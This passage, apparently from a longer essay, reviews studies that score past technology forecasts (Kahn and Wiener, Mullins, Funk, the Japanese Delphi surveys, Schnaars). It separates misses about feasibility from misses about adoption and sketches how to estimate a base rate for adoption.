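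In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade the forecasts from 1 (best) to 5. Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that grades 1 and 2 were for innovations that had materialised, 3 was for those that might still arrive, and 4 and 5 were for mistakes. About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average grade was 2 or better.

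Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, but no more than 50% were correct in any other field, such as transport, health or materials. The experts gave some of their best grades to forecasts of widespread computer use in business and satellites that broadcast directly to homes, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

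The list mixes feasibility and adoption, which this analysis has kept apart. The forecast about business computers concerned adoption, while the one about hibernation mostly concerned whether anyone could do it at all. This mixture is normal in the field. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines a technology forecast broadly enough to include predictions of an invention, its performance or how fast it spreads.

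Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations to arrive. A second list in the book supports this reading. Its 25 "less likely" innovations have odds that work out to between 17% and 83%, so Kahn and Wiener presumably put each item on the main list above 83%.

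### Forecasts with a date or a market

Muehlhauser later commissioned a larger study with a stricter rule. The study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), checked 435 forecasts from documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 succeeded (37%), compared with 56 of 135 about population (41%) and 17 of 91 about the economy (19%).

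Many of the failed forecasts were wrong only about timing. After removing outliers, Mullins had about 420 forecasts on all subjects, of which 152 succeeded. But 236 of the predicted events had happened at some date, so roughly 30% of the failed forecasts described events that occurred earlier or later than predicted.

Mullins distinguished a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010, which came true, from a forecast that they would be commonplace, which did not. The study compared success rates by subject, method and length of forecast, but not by whether the forecast was about existence or use.

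Business forecasts are more often about use, because they predict sales. Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, examined many of them in his book *Megamistakes* (1989), and The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Flawed Forecasts*, reports that only about 20% were accurate. The review doesn't give a sample size or scoring rule, so this figure is rougher than Albright's. According to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*, an earlier study by Schnaars and Conrad Berenson covered about 20 years of forecasts and found that fewer than one in four had come true.

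Schnaars thought that forecasters fell in love with the technology and forgot to ask who would buy it, what it would replace and whether it was worth the price. In 1972, for instance, someone predicted that Goodyear's moving pavements would be a $6 billion business in the 1980s. But in passages reproduced in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, he called computers the only industry where such dazzling predictions had consistently come true.

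Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, judged predictions by how large the market for each technology became. The magazine *Technology Review* named ten "breakthrough technologies" in 2001 and ten more in each year from 2003 to 2005. By about 2015, only four of the 40 had annual sales above $10 billion. Seven were too vague for Funk to measure. Lowering the threshold to $1 billion raises the number of successes to 12, so the hit rate depends heavily on the threshold.

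How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when someone checks it. Natural language processing, which the magazine chose in 2001, was still a market of less than $5 billion when Funk looked. It is now the basis of the chatbots that most American adults have tried.

The lower hit rates for sales suggest that use is harder to predict than invention, but different people made these forecasts about different things. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) offers a fairer comparison because it covers both kinds of prediction by Americans of the same period. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about technological change itself. But effects include more than adoption, so someone could correctly predict that most families would own a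 car and still be wrong about how cars would change cities.

### Why Japanese forecasts failed

The best evidence on why forecasts fail comes from Japan, where the government has surveyed experts about the next 30 years of technology roughly every five years since 1971. In these *Delphi* surveys, experts answer the same questions at least twice and see a summary of the group's answers before they reply again. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that panels of experts assessed the more than 4,300 topics in the first five surveys and judged that about 70% had come true at least partly.

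Most of those successes were partial. About 20 years after each survey, only 28% of the topics in the first and 10% of those in the fifth had fully come true, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) also reports a rate of about 70%, counting partial successes, for 1,596 topics mostly from surveys in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

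The panels also recorded why topics had failed, and technical problems were the most common reason overall. In medicine, technical problems affected more than 75% of the failures. In energy, transport and construction, cost was also a major obstacle and sometimes the most common one. In communications, another technology had often done the job first. Social problems and lack of need mattered more in the two surveys from the 1970s, which had more questions about society.

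So these experts were wrong more often about what engineers could build than about what people would use, partly because the later surveys included more basic science. Yokoo lists 13 important developments that experts had expected by 2009 but that hadn't happened. Seven, including an HIV vaccine and the wide industrial use of room-temperature superconductors, failed for purely technical reasons. Among the others, the panels blamed a social problem for the lack of a way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste, and ISDN, a worldwide digital telephone network, lost out to an alternative technology.

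A count like this misses some adoption problems, because if a technology never works, no one finds out whether people would have used it. Suppose that 30 of 100 predicted technologies never work, and that 20 of the 70 that do work find few users. Judges would attribute 60% of the failures to technical problems. Now suppose AI makes all 100 work, and the extra 30 are as likely to find users as the other 70. About nine of the 30 would still fail. Successes would rise from 50 to about 71, and the remaining 29 or so would all fail for lack of users.

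### Five misses and their causes

The table sorts five forecasts by what went wrong.

| Forecast | What happened | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|
| People can hibernate for months by 2000 | Nobody has managed it | Not feasible so far |
| Airlines buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990 | British Airways and Air France flew 14 Concordes | Feasible but costly, and partly blocked |
| Americans use 3 million picture phones by 1985 | Very few customers paid for the service | Feasible but unwanted at the time |
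| Western Europe has 370,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 | The six countries concerned had about 90,000 | Blocked, and costly |
| Fax machine sales reach 500,000 within a few years of 1968 | Sales neared 300,000 in 1987 | Late |

"Not feasible" is the hardest of these labels to justify. Ground squirrels hibernate for months, so no law of physics rules out hibernation in mammals, and AI might find a way for people to do it. More than one cause can also apply to the same technology. Concorde used far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise, which removed many of the routes that might have been profitable. Nuclear power faced both public opposition and rising costs.

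AT&T awed visitors to the 1964 New York World's Fair with its picture phone, but the product failed. Schnaars thought the high price was only part of the reason. He argued that the picture phone competed with the ordinary telephone rather than with business trips, which its promoters had expected it to replace. People had little need to see each other on a routine call and preferred to meet for an important conversation.

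In 1989 the picture phone looked like a technology that people clearly didn't want, yet video calls are now part of everyday life. *What lessons from Megamistakes continue to apply* points out that many of the forecasts Schnaars criticised were wrong mainly about timing. Video calling spread once it was a small addition to phones and computers that people already owned. A forecaster in 1989 could have measured demand for picture phones perfectly and still been wrong about how many people would eventually make video calls, because the product and its price later changed so much. AI could make other unpopular inventions popular by changing them and their prices in the same way.

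A failed forecast cannot always be excused by saying that the technology is late. Kay (1998) wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible "but we don't want them". Shops have since installed many self-service tills, but staff still run most supermarkets.

### What forecasters failed to expect

Forecasters also underestimate adoption. In an often-told case, the consultancy McKinsey advised AT&T in the early 1980s that Americans would have about 900,000 mobile phones by 2000. The actual number was more than 100 million. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites wireless telephony as a technology whose success surprised even some of its inventors and promoters.

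*Technology Review* made a similar mistake with smartphones, which had a $400 billion market by 2015. Its only related choices were mobile phone viruses in 2005 and ultra-private smartphones in 2014. Funk found eight technologies with markets above $10 billion that the magazine had never chosen, including cloud computing and tablets, and only four that it had. The editors consulted leading experts, apparently mostly university researchers, and Funk suspects this is why the magazine favoured research fields over products that combined cheap chips with fast internet connections.

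Experts can also be too pessimistic about what is possible. Japan's sixth survey asked experts when researchers would be able to clone livestock from body cells, and they answered 2015. Shortly afterwards, in February 1997, scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. The fifth survey had forecast that 46 life science developments would come after 2010, but the panels judged that 29 of them had come true at least partly by the end of 2009. Some of the panels' judgements were generous, though. For example, they counted AI that mimicked human thought as already partly achieved.

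It is harder to say whether forecasters more often expect events too early or too late. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that both errors were equally likely, and Mullins found the same. But these comparisons require the date an event happened, so they exclude forecasts of events that never did. Including those forecasts would make the typical forecast look more optimistic.

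### Judges and missing denominators

The futurist Andy Hines also graded Kahn and Wiener's list and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly happened by 2000, close to Albright's 45%. Another 25% had nearly happened, so a more lenient judge could have reported 74%.

Judges sometimes disagree widely about a forecaster's accuracy. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. An article repeating the claim linked to a list of them on Wikipedia, and the blogger Dan Luu checked that list and found that 7% of the predictions were accurate.

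Vague wording causes much of this trouble. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. This could mean one vaccine against everything or separate vaccines against many diseases. Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and that it was usually impossible to tell how difficult their forecasts had been. Difficulty matters because a forecaster can get a high hit rate from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will grow. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, but Muehlhauser doesn't find that baseline convincing.

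Lists of famous failures also leave out the total number of forecasts, so the five misses in the table could be five out of ten or five out of 500. They show that people sometimes do without a technology that experts expected them to use, but not how often. The story about mobile phones has the same weakness. As Muehlhauser observes, people who believe in long-range forecasting usually list predictions that came true, while sceptics list embarrassing ones.

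Albright, Mullins and Funk counted both hits and misses, but only for technologies that someone thought worth predicting, so their samples don't represent everything that engineers could build. Forecasters may choose the most promising technologies, which would raise the hit rate, or the most exciting ones, which would probably lower it.

### A starting point and how to adjust it

To estimate the second factor in the two-factor rule, a forecaster would want to know how often most potential users adopt a technology once it works and AI has made it cheap. None of the scored sets of forecasts measures this. Excluding the Japanese surveys, which had many partial successes, strict judges found that roughly 37% to 50% of forecasts came true in the sets that were mostly about whether something would happen. Forecasts of large markets succeed perhaps 10% to 25% of the time.

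Dividing the second range by the first gives a rough estimate of how often a technology is adopted once it has been developed. The lowest result is 20% (10% divided by 50%) and the highest is about 68% (25% divided by 37%). The two ranges come from different forecasts, so this is a starting point and not a measured base rate. It is also too wide to settle the argument about cultivated meat, since the critic's 40% is near the middle and Bentham's Bulldog's 70% is just above the top. But 95% is far above the range, so someone who starts there needs strong evidence about the particular product.

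The first adjustment depends on the technology's field. Albright attributes the success of computing forecasts to long, steady trends, in which falling costs brought in more people who improved the technology further. Schnaars also thought that a consistent direction of change mattered more than its speed. If AI produces such trends in farming, medicine and construction, forecasts in those fields may become as reliable as those about computers. However, computers mostly competed with clerks, typewriters and filing cabinets, none of which were getting cheaper nearly as fast. The upward adjustment should therefore be smaller for a product whose rivals also benefit from AI.

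A forecaster should also raise the estimate if users can get the technology without changing their habits, as they did when video calling came with their phones, and lower it if the forecast names one design instead of a need that several designs could meet. In 1992, it was much safer to predict that people around the world would exchange data than that they would do it over ISDN.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when. It may therefore make sense to ask experts about the adoption ceiling and use data on similar products to estimate the lag.

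Odds make these adjustments easier to calculate. A 40% chance is odds of two to three. If a feature of the product is twice as common among successful technologies as among failures, the odds double to four to three, or 57%. If another feature is half as common among successes as among failures, the odds halve and the estimate returns to 40%. If the features overlap, the calculation counts the same evidence twice. For example, "cheap" and "fits existing habits" might overlap when a product runs on phones that people already own.

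Researchers could build a better base rate by listing every new product that went on sale in a given year, whether or not anyone had predicted its success, and counting how many had won most of their potential users 20 years later. The International Energy Agency's list of 640 technologies partly does this because it includes those that stalled. But it covers only energy and has tracked progress only since 2020, which is less time than the fax machine took to become widely used.
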